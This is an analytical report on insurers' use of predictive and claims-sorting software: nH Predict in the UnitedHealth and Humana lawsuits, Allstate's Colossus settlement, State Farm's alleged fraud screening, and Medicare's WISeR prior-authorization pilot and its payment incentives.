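UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled, and its rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who saw only the published total would have missed the change. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied post-acute requests about three times as often as requests in general, and Humana denied them more than 16 times as often.

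The patients suing UnitedHealth cite the increase as evidence against nH Predict. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), their lawyers, Riebel, Asp and colleagues, wrote that the company had denied over a fifth of claims for "continued" post-acute care. But the Senate figures count requests for admission. They don't show how often UnitedHealthcare ended a stay it had already approved, the decision that a forecast of days affects most directly.

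A second difficulty is that Druga swore naviHealth uses the model only for skilled nursing. Multiplying the denial rates by the number of requests gives about 22,200 denials by UnitedHealthcare in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. About 31,300 (60%) of the roughly 52,300 additional denials were for skilled nursing, and the other 40% were for the other two types of facility. If Druga is right, the model can't have directly caused that 40%.

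A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 complicates this account. It describes a coordinator who runs nH Predict while the patient is still in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. Used that way, the model could influence whether a patient goes to a rehabilitation facility, a nursing home or straight home. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document is wrong to the extent it suggests that the model decided on admissions.

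Even the skilled nursing increase has other possible causes. Until November 2023, according to documents obtained by STAT, naviHealth barred its frontline reviewers from approving care for certain groups of patients, including most people who already lived in a nursing home. These requests went straight to medical directors, who almost always denied them, according to a current and a former employee. naviHealth rejected that description and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. Such a rule could raise denials without any forecast. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software in 2021. According to the minutes of one meeting, a model for automatic approvals led to more denials because of evidence that reviewers had previously missed.

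The other insurers' figures make it even harder to blame nH Predict for the whole rise, because insurers can evidently deny much of this care with or without it. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly. CVS had the highest rate for skilled nursing throughout, and UnitedHealthcare's combined rate in 2022 was still the lowest of the three. The subcommittee found that CVS increased the number of post-acute requests subject to prior authorization by 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by about 40%. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions on how to evaluate those requests.

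The figures do show a steep rise at one company in the years when naviHealth was taking over its post-acute reviews, which is a good reason to demand the company's records. The subcommittee called the data troubling whether the cause was predictive technology or human discretion. LeadingAge's *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the same three insurers in July 2026, after a federal inspector general found continuing and in some cases worsening barriers to post-acute care.

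### The "90% error rate"

The best-known figure about nH Predict comes from the original complaint against UnitedHealth. It alleged that over 90% of denials based on the model's estimates are reversed when patients appeal, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. Many accounts shortened this to a 90% error rate. The lawyers' 2026 motion gives a different figure, over 80%, for appealed denials of prior authorization. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations about reversal rates and says some of them seem to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

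Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it describes only the denials that patients appealed. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of those that are reversed, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the wrongful share of all denials is:

*a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

Nobody knows *u*, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Suppose patients appeal 0.2% of denials, the figure critics often use, and win 90% of the time. Of 100,000 denials, they would appeal 200 and win 180. The wrongful share of all denials would be 0.18% if the other 99,800 were all correct and 99.98% if they were all wrong, so the reversal rate is compatible with almost any error rate.

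The gap between the lowest and highest possible values is 1 − *a*, so the range narrows only as more patients appeal. With half of all denials appealed and the same 90% reversal rate, the wrongful share would lie between 45% and 95%. For nursing-home cutoffs, the true appeal rate is probably well above 0.2%. Fast-track appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers that ended rehabilitation services rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to over 227,000 in 2022. A naviHealth supervisor also told staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first months of 2023. Calculating the appeal rate would also require the number of cutoffs.

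Appeal outcomes are also an unreliable guide to whether a denial was correct. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, was forecast to need 15 days, although her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. When the company stopped paying, she lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered it to cover her whole stay of nearly three months. Whether her denial counts as upheld or reversed depends on the level of appeal. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost a third within days of the second win, so his case alone produced three denials and a reversal rate of 67%. A former case manager said that naviHealth almost always issued another denial after a patient won. The company replied that an obstacle to discharge may have been resolved in the meantime, or that it may disagree with the outside reviewer.

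A random sample avoids most of these problems because it includes people who never appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 13% of those requests met Medicare's rules, which would amount to 84,812 wrongful denials that year. The review covered every kind of care across the industry, so it doesn't establish an error rate for nH Predict. But it does show how misleading a reversal rate can be, since these insurers fully or partly reversed about 81% of appealed denials in 2024, more than six times the 13% found in the sample.

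If 13% of denials were wrongful, that would still be serious, and post-acute care was among the areas where the inspector general found wrongful denials most often. A high reversal rate should also worry an insurer, since it means that many people who challenged a decision were right or had evidence the insurer lacked. The insurer could use its own records to find out which. The claim that nH Predict is wrong nine times out of ten lacks comparable support.

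### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The case against UnitedHealth is named after Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his nursing-home care after about 19 days, and his appeals failed. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023. Nearly all the plaintiffs allege that coverage for a stay ended after 8 to 19 days. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit".

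On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the case because the Medicare Act overrides state-law claims that would require a court to decide whether a patient was entitled to more care or whether a clinical judgment was reasonable. He let two claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. The plan documents said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care. A court only has to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with those documents to decide whether the company kept that promise. Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those terms.

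This resembles the surviving claim against Cigna, which also depends on a promise about who would decide. The wording here is looser because it includes clinical staff as well as doctors. UnitedHealth could argue that a coordinator who sets a review date and a medical director who signs the denial together fulfill the promise. The patients answer that employees who aren't free to depart from a forecast don't make a decision. If they prove that employees lacked this freedom, they may win without showing that any particular denial was medically wrong, but a win would not establish how accurate the model is.

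UnitedHealth wanted the court to settle first whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the case in this way, and on March 9, 2026 she ruled on what the company must hand over. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires it to produce, among other things:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
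- policies and training materials for skilled nursing claims since January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealthcare began using the model
- performance, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
- projected savings on post-acute care from the purchase of naviHealth
- records of the company's internal AI Review Board concerning the model, and the names of the board's members.

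Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the model, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. She also denied requests for general financial data and for documents about facilities where the evidence before her indicated that the company doesn't use nH Predict.

Without the data and code, the patients' experts will struggle to test whether the model underestimates the needs of particular groups, such as people with several illnesses. But the personnel records may be more useful for the question that survived, because source code can't show whether a supervisor threatened a coordinator who asked for five more days. The Senate investigators similarly wrote that informal pressure on employees is "unlikely to be captured in computer code".

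UnitedHealth also said in February 2026 that it had offered to give the plaintiffs records for a valid random sample of the proposed class, and that they had never responded. It made the offer to help identify more of the staff involved. If the sample included complete medical records, independent doctors could use it to estimate how many denials were wrong, including those that nobody appealed.

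At a hearing on September 1, 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to a minute entry from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). She gave both sides until September 14 to propose new dates for other deadlines. UnitedHealth Group filed its new answer on September 4, admitting basic facts, such as Lokken's fractures and the end of his coverage, but denying the central allegations about nH Predict. The court had not certified a class by then, and the company argued that certification would be inappropriate.

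### Barrows v. Humana

Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar class action, *Barrows v. Humana*, which patients filed soon after STAT's November 2023 article. One of the families involved is Susan Hagood's. In late 2022, Hagood, who was 80, was in a North Carolina hospital with kidney failure, an infection and painful swelling near her spine. Her doctors recommended a long-term acute care hospital. Humana refused to pay for one but agreed to pay for a nursing home, where she developed sepsis. Her son said that Humana stopped paying for the nursing home after two weeks, and an administrative law judge rejected the family's appeal.

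Only the second of these denials fits the theory about nH Predict. According to Druga's statement, naviHealth doesn't use the model for long-term acute care hospitals, so it probably played no part in the first. Humana responded that it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests, and that only physician medical directors deny them. The Senate investigators could not determine how far Humana used predictive technology in its denials, but they found an August 2020 company policy acknowledging that some contractors might use artificial intelligence in their work for Humana. An insurer in that position may be able to say truthfully that its doctors sign every denial, even if it knows little about the software that sent them the cases.

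## Injury and property claims: Colossus and the State Farm lawsuit

When a health insurer refuses to pay, it has to send a letter, and the patient can appeal. Car and home insurers can leave people short of money without denying a claim, by offering too little for an injury or taking eight months to pay for a leaking roof. Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, used a program called Colossus to suggest payments for people hurt in crashes, and it settled with state regulators over the program in 2010. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, which is still pending, two Black homeowners allege that fraud-screening software subjects claims like theirs to extra paperwork and delay.

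### How Colossus values an injury

A person hurt in a crash can usually seek two kinds of damages. Special damages cover losses with a known cost, such as medical bills and lost wages. General damages, which Colossus estimates, cover harm without a bill, such as pain. The regulators' agreement with Allstate, included in the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), explains the steps in that estimate.

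An adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, answers prompts from Colossus about the injury, treatment and prognosis. The program has about 600 injury profiles and about 10,000 rules for judging severity. It assigns the injury "trauma severity points", from zero to hundreds of thousands, and uses a curve to convert them into a range of dollar amounts. The adjuster also enters the special damages, which the program adds, and the claimant's share of the blame for the crash, which reduces the total.

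Suppose the curve gives $8,000 to $10,000 for a neck injury, the medical bills come to $5,000, and the claimant was 20% at fault. Adding the bills gives $13,000 to $15,000, and the suggested payment is 80% of that, or $10,400 to $12,000.

At Allstate, an experienced employee known as an Evaluation Consultant then reviewed the file with the adjuster and set an "Evaluation Range". The adjuster negotiated within that range unless new information came up.

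### How an insurer's settings can lower the range

The dollar values in Colossus come from past settlements, so they measure what insurers have paid and not what an injury is worth by some outside standard. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate "tuned" the curve to match recent settlements in each of its regions, which numbered 119 by 2010. The tuning rules in the agreement rely mainly on the payment rate:

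payment rate = total paid ÷ total recommended by Colossus

If the rate is below 0.98 or above 1.02, Allstate generally adjusts the curve to return it to about 1. Suppose Colossus recommends $10,000 for an injury and adjusters keep settling for an average of 5% less than the recommendation. The next tuning lowers the recommendation to $9,500, the one after that to $9,025, and the tenth to just under $6,000. Allstate had tuned every region at least ten times by 2010. In practice, payments don't necessarily fall this way, because inflation pushes settlements up and injured people can refuse low offers or sue. But the formula does not distinguish a fair settlement from one that someone accepted because they needed to pay rent.

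The recommendation also depends on which past settlements the insurer includes. Suppose ten people had equally severe injuries, and nine settled for $10,000 while the tenth, who had a good lawyer, got $30,000. The average is $12,000. If the insurer drops the largest settlement as an outlier, the average falls to $10,000, and the recommended settlement for the next person with that injury is about 17% lower.

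An adjuster can also lower the result by leaving out a symptom, since a less serious description should earn fewer points. A supervisor could catch the omission by comparing the entries with the medical records, but could not detect from a single file that the curve was too low, because the medical details would be correct and the offer would match the recommendation.

### What the regulators found at Allstate

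Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the examination, which began in March 2009. Allstate had started evaluating Colossus in the 1990s. It was redesigning its claims process at the time because its injury payments were rising faster than inflation and faster than the industry's payments. The examiners reviewed more than a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million injury claims, and interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators".

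The lead regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", but they found that Allstate's managers needed to more closely supervise the choice of settlements used to tune Colossus. According to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay 10m to states in claims handling settlement*, the examiners saw "too much subjectivity" in that choice. They found no evidence that any particular selection or tuning was improper, or that Allstate required employees to settle near the Colossus figure.

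The examination was supposed to include a third phase, a review of individual claim files, but the lead regulators decided it was unnecessary. The agreement therefore contains no finding about whether Allstate paid any particular claim properly, which weakens the conclusion about underpayment. Payment data can show whether Allstate paid what Colossus recommended, but not whether those recommendations were too low. Experienced adjusters from outside the company could check this by valuing a sample of files without seeing the program's figure, but the agreement describes no such test.

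Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled over 90% of those within the Evaluation Range. A consultant set that range after considering the Colossus value along with other facts, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often employees followed the software. Calculating an override rate would require the number of times consultants departed from the Colossus value, which isn't in the agreement.

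Allstate agreed to pay $10 million, and Insurance Journal (2010) put the number of participating states at 45. None of the money was for claimants. The four lead states got $50,000 each for their expenses, and the rest was for training state examiners to review claims software. Allstate neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, but it agreed to:

- tell claimants by letter that it may use Colossus, as "only one factor among many"
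- follow written rules for choosing the settlements used in tuning, and have its internal auditors check
- set no rule requiring employees to settle claims based solely on the Colossus value
- give employees no incentive to settle above or below that value.

The ban on incentives addresses the kind of pressure that naviHealth's staff described, but its wording does not cover a bonus for settling at exactly the Colossus figure, because such a bonus would reward neither a higher nor a lower payment. ProgramBusiness described the promise differently, as a ban on extra pay for settling close to the software's figure. The agreement provided for annual compliance reviews and expired at the end of 2015.

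Low payments are also hard to challenge in a class action, because each person's loss depends on what their own claim was worth. In April 2026 a federal appeals court voted 10 to 7 to undo a class covering 90,000 totaled used vehicles, whose owners said State Farm had undervalued them. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reports that the court upheld the company's right to show that it had paid individual owners a fair price.

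### The allegations in Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm, the largest US home insurer, in December 2022, and Riian Wynn later joined the suit. Hail had damaged the roof of Huskey's home in Matteson, Illinois, in June 2021. She alleges that State Farm took more than a month to respond and that its adjuster declined to inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after she filed the claim, the company agreed to pay only for interior repairs, and the roof kept leaking into her kitchen and bathrooms.

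In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off Wynn's townhome in Evanston and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbor, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn says that State Farm demanded documents, estimates and inspections from her that it did not require of the neighbor, took about three months longer to handle her claim, and covered less of the work. Her claim took over eight months and at least 50 contacts with State Farm employees.

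In *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, Huskey and Wynn (2023) allege that State Farm uses software to sort claims by complexity and likelihood of fraud. They say the company pays "no touch" and "low touch" claims almost immediately and gives "high touch" claims more scrutiny. They argue that this sorting has a disparate impact, but do not allege that anyone intended to discriminate. Under disparate impact theory, a policy that doesn't mention race can be illegal if it burdens one race more than another without sufficient justification. A model that never receives a customer's race can still learn to use facts that correlate with it, such as a zip code.

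Fraud screening can also reinforce its own errors. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups, and 2% of each group's claims are fraudulent. If it investigates a random 30% of the first group's claims and a random 10% of the second's, it will find about 60 frauds in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on those results would rate the first group as three times as risky as the second, although their true fraud rates are equal.

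### The survey behind the complaint

The statistical evidence comes from a 2021 survey by the online polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the complaint's percentages, assuming a simple random sample in which everyone answered every question.

| Experience with the claim | White | Black | Gap in percentage points |
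|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% | 9 (1 to 17) |
| State Farm asked for more documents | 46% | 64% | 18 (9 to 27) |
| Three or more contacts with employees | 49% | 58% | 9 (0 to 18) |

The gap in document requests is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The other two gaps could be small. In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) called the survey's cutoffs "patently arbitrary" and said there was no sign that the survey had controlled for anything other than race. The second objection is more serious. For instance, if the Black respondents more often had older roofs or larger losses, their claims might have taken longer under any system.

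State Farm also objected that the plaintiffs had not identified the algorithms, explained how they were biased or shown that they had affected these two claims. The survey can't supply that evidence because it covered customers' experiences, not what happened inside the company. Adjusters could have produced the same differences without any software. Some roof disputes at State Farm may also have nothing to do with race or screening tools. In *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma, still faces suit*, Hand (2026) reports on hundreds of customers who said the company had not adequately repaired or replaced their storm-damaged roofs.

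The proposed class is also broad and would include any Black customer in the six states who had to send extra documents, had at least three contacts with claims handlers or waited more than a month. That describes 134 of the 151 Black respondents. But 61% of the white respondents weren't paid within a month either, so meeting the definition is not a sign that software flagged the claim.

### Which claims survived, and where the case stands

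Judge Virginia Kendall ruled on the motion on September 11, 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) sets out what remained of the case under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination:

- The claim of discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home survived. Lenders require home insurance, and Kendall held that it remains such a service after the buyer moves in.
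- The claim that State Farm had made the homes "unavailable" failed, because neither woman had adequately alleged that the company's delay forced her out.
- The claim of discrimination in real estate transactions failed under an appeals court precedent that excludes insurers.
- Huskey lost her request for an order changing State Farm's practices because she was no longer a customer, though Wynn's request could proceed.

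Kendall found the link between the software and the racial gaps plausible and wrote that the plaintiffs didn't yet need an "airtight" statistical disparity. State Farm had also argued that the suit would interfere with Illinois's regulation of insurers. Kendall saw no conflict so far but allowed the company to raise the point again.

The plaintiffs then had to find out what software State Farm uses. In February 2024 Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani wrote that neither they nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". His order is on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. State Farm wanted to limit the first stage of evidence gathering to machine learning and AI. Harjani found this too narrow because it might leave out other algorithms that sort claims, but he also rejected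 the plaintiffs' broader proposal. As with PxDx, a definition limited to AI could have excluded a simple set of rules with the same effect.

The case has moved slowly. In April 2024 the court paused the plaintiffs' subpoenas to seven outside companies, including two software suppliers, while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. In January 2025 it granted the order, leaving the plaintiffs free to try again, and denied most of their motion to make State Farm hand over more information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court had not certified a class. The court had reserved data on claims across the class, which could best test the survey's findings, for a second stage.

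Another suit in the same court has progressed further. Connectors Realty Group alleges that State Farm treats claims from Black-majority zip codes in Illinois as presumptively fraudulent. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured’s Discrimination Claims* (2024) reports that a judge refused to decide the case in the insurer's favor before trial.

### Why a signature on denials would not help

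The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth say that people gave their cases too little attention, whereas Wynn dealt with State Farm's employees at least 50 times. If her allegations are right, the software harmed her by sending her claim to people for review. Allowing software to approve claims or refer them to a person, but not to deny them, is a reasonable safeguard when the review is quick. But for a homeowner with a leaking ceiling, months of review can cause much of the same harm as a denial.

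A law requiring a person to sign every denial would not apply to a low offer, a referral to fraud investigators or a third request for the same receipts. Extending the law to those steps might not help much, because employees often carry them out already. At Allstate, an adjuster and a consultant both considered a claim's value, but neither could tell from the file whether the curve was too low.

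Regulators would need to look at many claims together. For Colossus, they would need to check which settlements the insurer used to tune the software and compare its recommendations with independent valuations. For fraud screening, they could compare how often the software flags similar claims from different groups, how long the flagged claims take and how many prove fraudulent. The insurer would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to measure how much fraud the software misses in the group it flags less often.

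## Medicare's WISeR pilot: reviewers paid from the spending they prevent

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began a pilot program called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which is due to run through 2031. Six technology companies review requests for certain treatments in six states, and each earns a share of the money Medicare saves when a refusal stands. This incentive is part of a published formula, whereas the evidence that naviHealth staff were under pressure to end care came from leaked documents, and the company disputes it. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, encourages the WISeR companies to use AI and requires a clinician to review every refusal.

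### What the companies review

CMS assigned one company to each state: Cohere Health to Texas, Genzeon to New Jersey, Humata Health to Oklahoma, Innovaccer to Ohio, Virtix Health to Washington and Zyter to Arizona.

The services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, treatments for pain such as epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators, incontinence devices, and the diagnosis and treatment of impotence, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). CMS postponed two other procedures planned for the first year. Published counts differ. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) gives 13 services, *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* (West) gives 14, and *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University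 School of Public Health, 2026) gives 41 types. The gap probably comes from how each source groups related procedures, since one service can cover several billing codes under CMS's rules.

About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of these services in 2024. Nationally, 86% of patients who used the services were treated for pain, but skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on them. The average price of a skin substitute treatment rose from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Prior authorization can't lower a price, and CMS separately cut its payment rates for skin substitutes nationwide. It expects that cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. KFF therefore expected the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year.

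### From the request to the refusal

A doctor who wants to give an epidural injection can send a request to the company directly or through Medicare's regional contractor. The company's software and clinicians check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets a target of three days for an answer, or two if a delay could endanger the patient's life or health.

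Before refusing a request, the company must have a clinician review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules. The guide sets no minimum time for this review and no rule on whether the clinician sees the software's recommendation first. The company can also refuse a request that contains technical errors or too little information.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. To file a formal appeal, the doctor must first treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. Doctors can also skip the request and treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The doctor has 45 days to send the medical records, and the company has three days to decide once it has them.

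CMS planned to begin exempting doctors from review in July 2026 if they had submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. An exemption lasts at least a year. A reviewing company earns nothing from refusing an exempt doctor's request, so its decisions help determine which doctors it can keep earning money from.

### How the payment works

For each refused request that qualifies, CMS calculates:

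payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare pays in the area for an encounter that includes the service. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in the state in 2025, so that the company isn't paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% if the company earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% if it earns 60% to 84%, and 90% if it earns less.

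Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10%. The company earns $225 for a refusal at the highest quality level, $213.75 at the middle level and $202.50 at the lowest, and nothing for an approval. With the same discount, it would earn up to $3,870 for refusing a nerve stimulator at KFF's average 2024 price of $17,200.

The company loses the $225 if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it. It also loses the money if the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal, even if CMS has already paid the company. But if the patient gives up and goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, so the company keeps the payment even if the refusal was wrong.

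CMS argues that the design encourages companies to get the first decision right. As CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains, a company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service but must bear the cost of every resubmission. The strength of that incentive depends on the numbers. Suppose a second review costs the company $50, always ends in approval, and happens whenever a doctor resubmits. If *q* is the share of refusals that doctors resubmit, an average refusal earns:

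$225 × (1 − *q*) − $50 × *q*

This is positive until *q* reaches about 82%, or about 99% for the stimulator. The cost of repeat reviews would discourage doubtful refusals only if doctors contested nearly all of them or the service was cheap.

The quality multiplier is also a weak deterrent. A company with 1,000 standing refusals at the highest quality level earns $225,000. At the lowest level, it would need about 1,112 refusals, or 11% more, to earn the same amount. CMS has stronger penalties, including withholding payment and removing a company from the pilot, but they are discretionary.

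A Medicare spokesperson told KFF Health News that the companies "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates". The formula contains no denial rate, but a company still earns more when more of its refusals stand. If two companies each receive 10,000 requests for the $1,000 service, and 1,000 refusals stand at the first and 2,000 at the second, the second earns twice as much. By contrast, Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews.

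### What the released records contain

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in October.

Status reports from the first few months show that companies missed the 72-hour target on many requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved.

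About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. "Auto-affirming is the only path available," it wrote, because CMS would not delay the start. Approving every request would have earned Innovaccer nothing. It is unclear how fully the company followed this plan, since Ohio doctors complained in March of waiting weeks for answers. An April status report described some features as still incomplete.

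CMS also sent warning letters to four of the six companies.

| Date in 2026 | Company | CMS's concern | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Genzeon | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| February 20 | Innovaccer | Its portal did not work by an extended deadline of February 5 | None in the October release |
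| February 27 | Zyter | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It said the problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process" |
| March 17 | Virtix | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the October release |

Three of the letters concern delays and missing paperwork, and only the one to Virtix questions the refusals themselves. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the agency's findings concerned the company's operations, including basic deadlines, not the accuracy of its AI. The high refusal rate at Virtix is a good reason to audit its decisions, but it doesn't show how many were wrong.

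The delays affected patients even when their requests were eventually approved. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a patient named Edgerly whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. Reviewers refused his epidural injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, over seven weeks after the first application. He had tried to pay for it himself, but the provider wouldn't let him. Under the payment formula, the company would earn nothing from a refusal it later reversed, but it would also owe nothing for the delay. Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes the pilot, and the hospitals have an interest in fewer reviews, so these accounts can't show how common such cases are.

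### Did the doctors in Texas change the software's decisions?

In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures reported in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So about 58% of the requests not approved at first were approved later.

If Cohere's physicians approved those 220 requests using the same documents, they were exercising real judgment, and each time they gave up money the company could have earned from a refusal. Other descriptions of Cohere's process fit this reading. West reports that most online requests are approved in real time, and according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*, the system sends the requests it flags to a clinician. But in that case the 380 were referrals, not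 yet refusals, and the software may not have recommended refusing any of them.

It is also possible that clinicians had already confirmed the 380 as refusals, as CMS requires, and the patients' doctors then sent more records or argued the case by phone. Doctors interviewed by Washington Post Intelligence described high initial denial rates and demands for extra documents, according to RISE's *New report*. Some elderly patients had to make return visits solely to strengthen their files. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, told Tahir that his clinic wanted him to make another trip "just to fill out a piece of paper". He didn't go, because the drive takes two and a half hours each way. If missing paperwork explains most of the Texas reversals, the initial refusals may often have been correct given the incomplete files, and the later approvals are weak evidence of whether a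 reviewer would challenge the software.

Both things probably happened. Cohere could settle the question by reporting how many of the 220 had new documents. Even if the software had recommended refusing all 380 and physicians had changed 220 of those recommendations without new evidence, the override rate would be 22% of all 1,000 recommendations. The catch rate is the share of the software's wrong recommendations that physicians corrected. It would still be unknown, because the figures don't show which recommendations were wrong, including any among the 620 quick approvals.

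PYMNTS compares the Texas figures with Medicare Advantage, where insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. The lower approval rate in Texas is weak evidence that WISeR is stricter, because CMS chose services it considers prone to waste or fraud, and one would expect fewer approvals for those even if reviewers made no mistakes. KFF's Medicare Advantage data do not separate requests by type of service, though denial rates can differ greatly between services, as UnitedHealthcare's much higher rate for post-acute care showed. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that insurers' denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025, and the 16% in Texas falls within that range. A fair test would compare approval rates for the same procedure in the same state.

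Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office running the pilot, said he expected some difference from Medicare Advantage, particularly at the start. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to submit.

Ohio's figures show another difficulty with approval rates, which may leave out dismissed and pending cases. Innovaccer's slides for the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) put approvals at about 80%, but also show that the company dismissed about 22% of 45,000 cases and was waiting for records on another 15%. The company dismisses cases for problems such as an ineligible doctor or a service outside the pilot, and nobody reviews those cases for medical necessity. If the 80% refers to the remaining cases, Innovaccer had approved only about half of the 45,000.

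Cohere and Innovaccer reported approving most requests, while Virtix refused more than it approved under the same payment formula. Companies paid this way therefore don't always refuse most requests. But the figures cover different months, and the companies may have received different kinds of requests, so the comparison can't establish how much the incentive affected borderline cases.

### Fewer procedures, for reasons still unknown

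The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect is a research letter in the medical journal JAMA by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 through June 2026. Patients in the pilot states received epidural steroid injections 15% less often than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other services in the analysis was nearly 20% lower.

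These declines include more than refusals. Some doctors may have stopped requesting treatments because they expected the company to refuse or didn't want to do the paperwork. Others may have postponed treatments, which would fit the finding that the gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. If doctors avoid requests altogether, Medicare saves money without paying the company for a refusal.

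The study cannot distinguish wasteful care from necessary care. Hannah Neprash, its lead author, called this "the key question we can't yet answer". A 15% drop in injections would be a success if most of the injections avoided would have done little good, and a serious failure if most of the patients needed them. To find out, researchers would need to follow patients' pain, function and later treatment, and compare the medical records of those who did and didn't get the injections.

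### Medicare's defence and the fight in Congress

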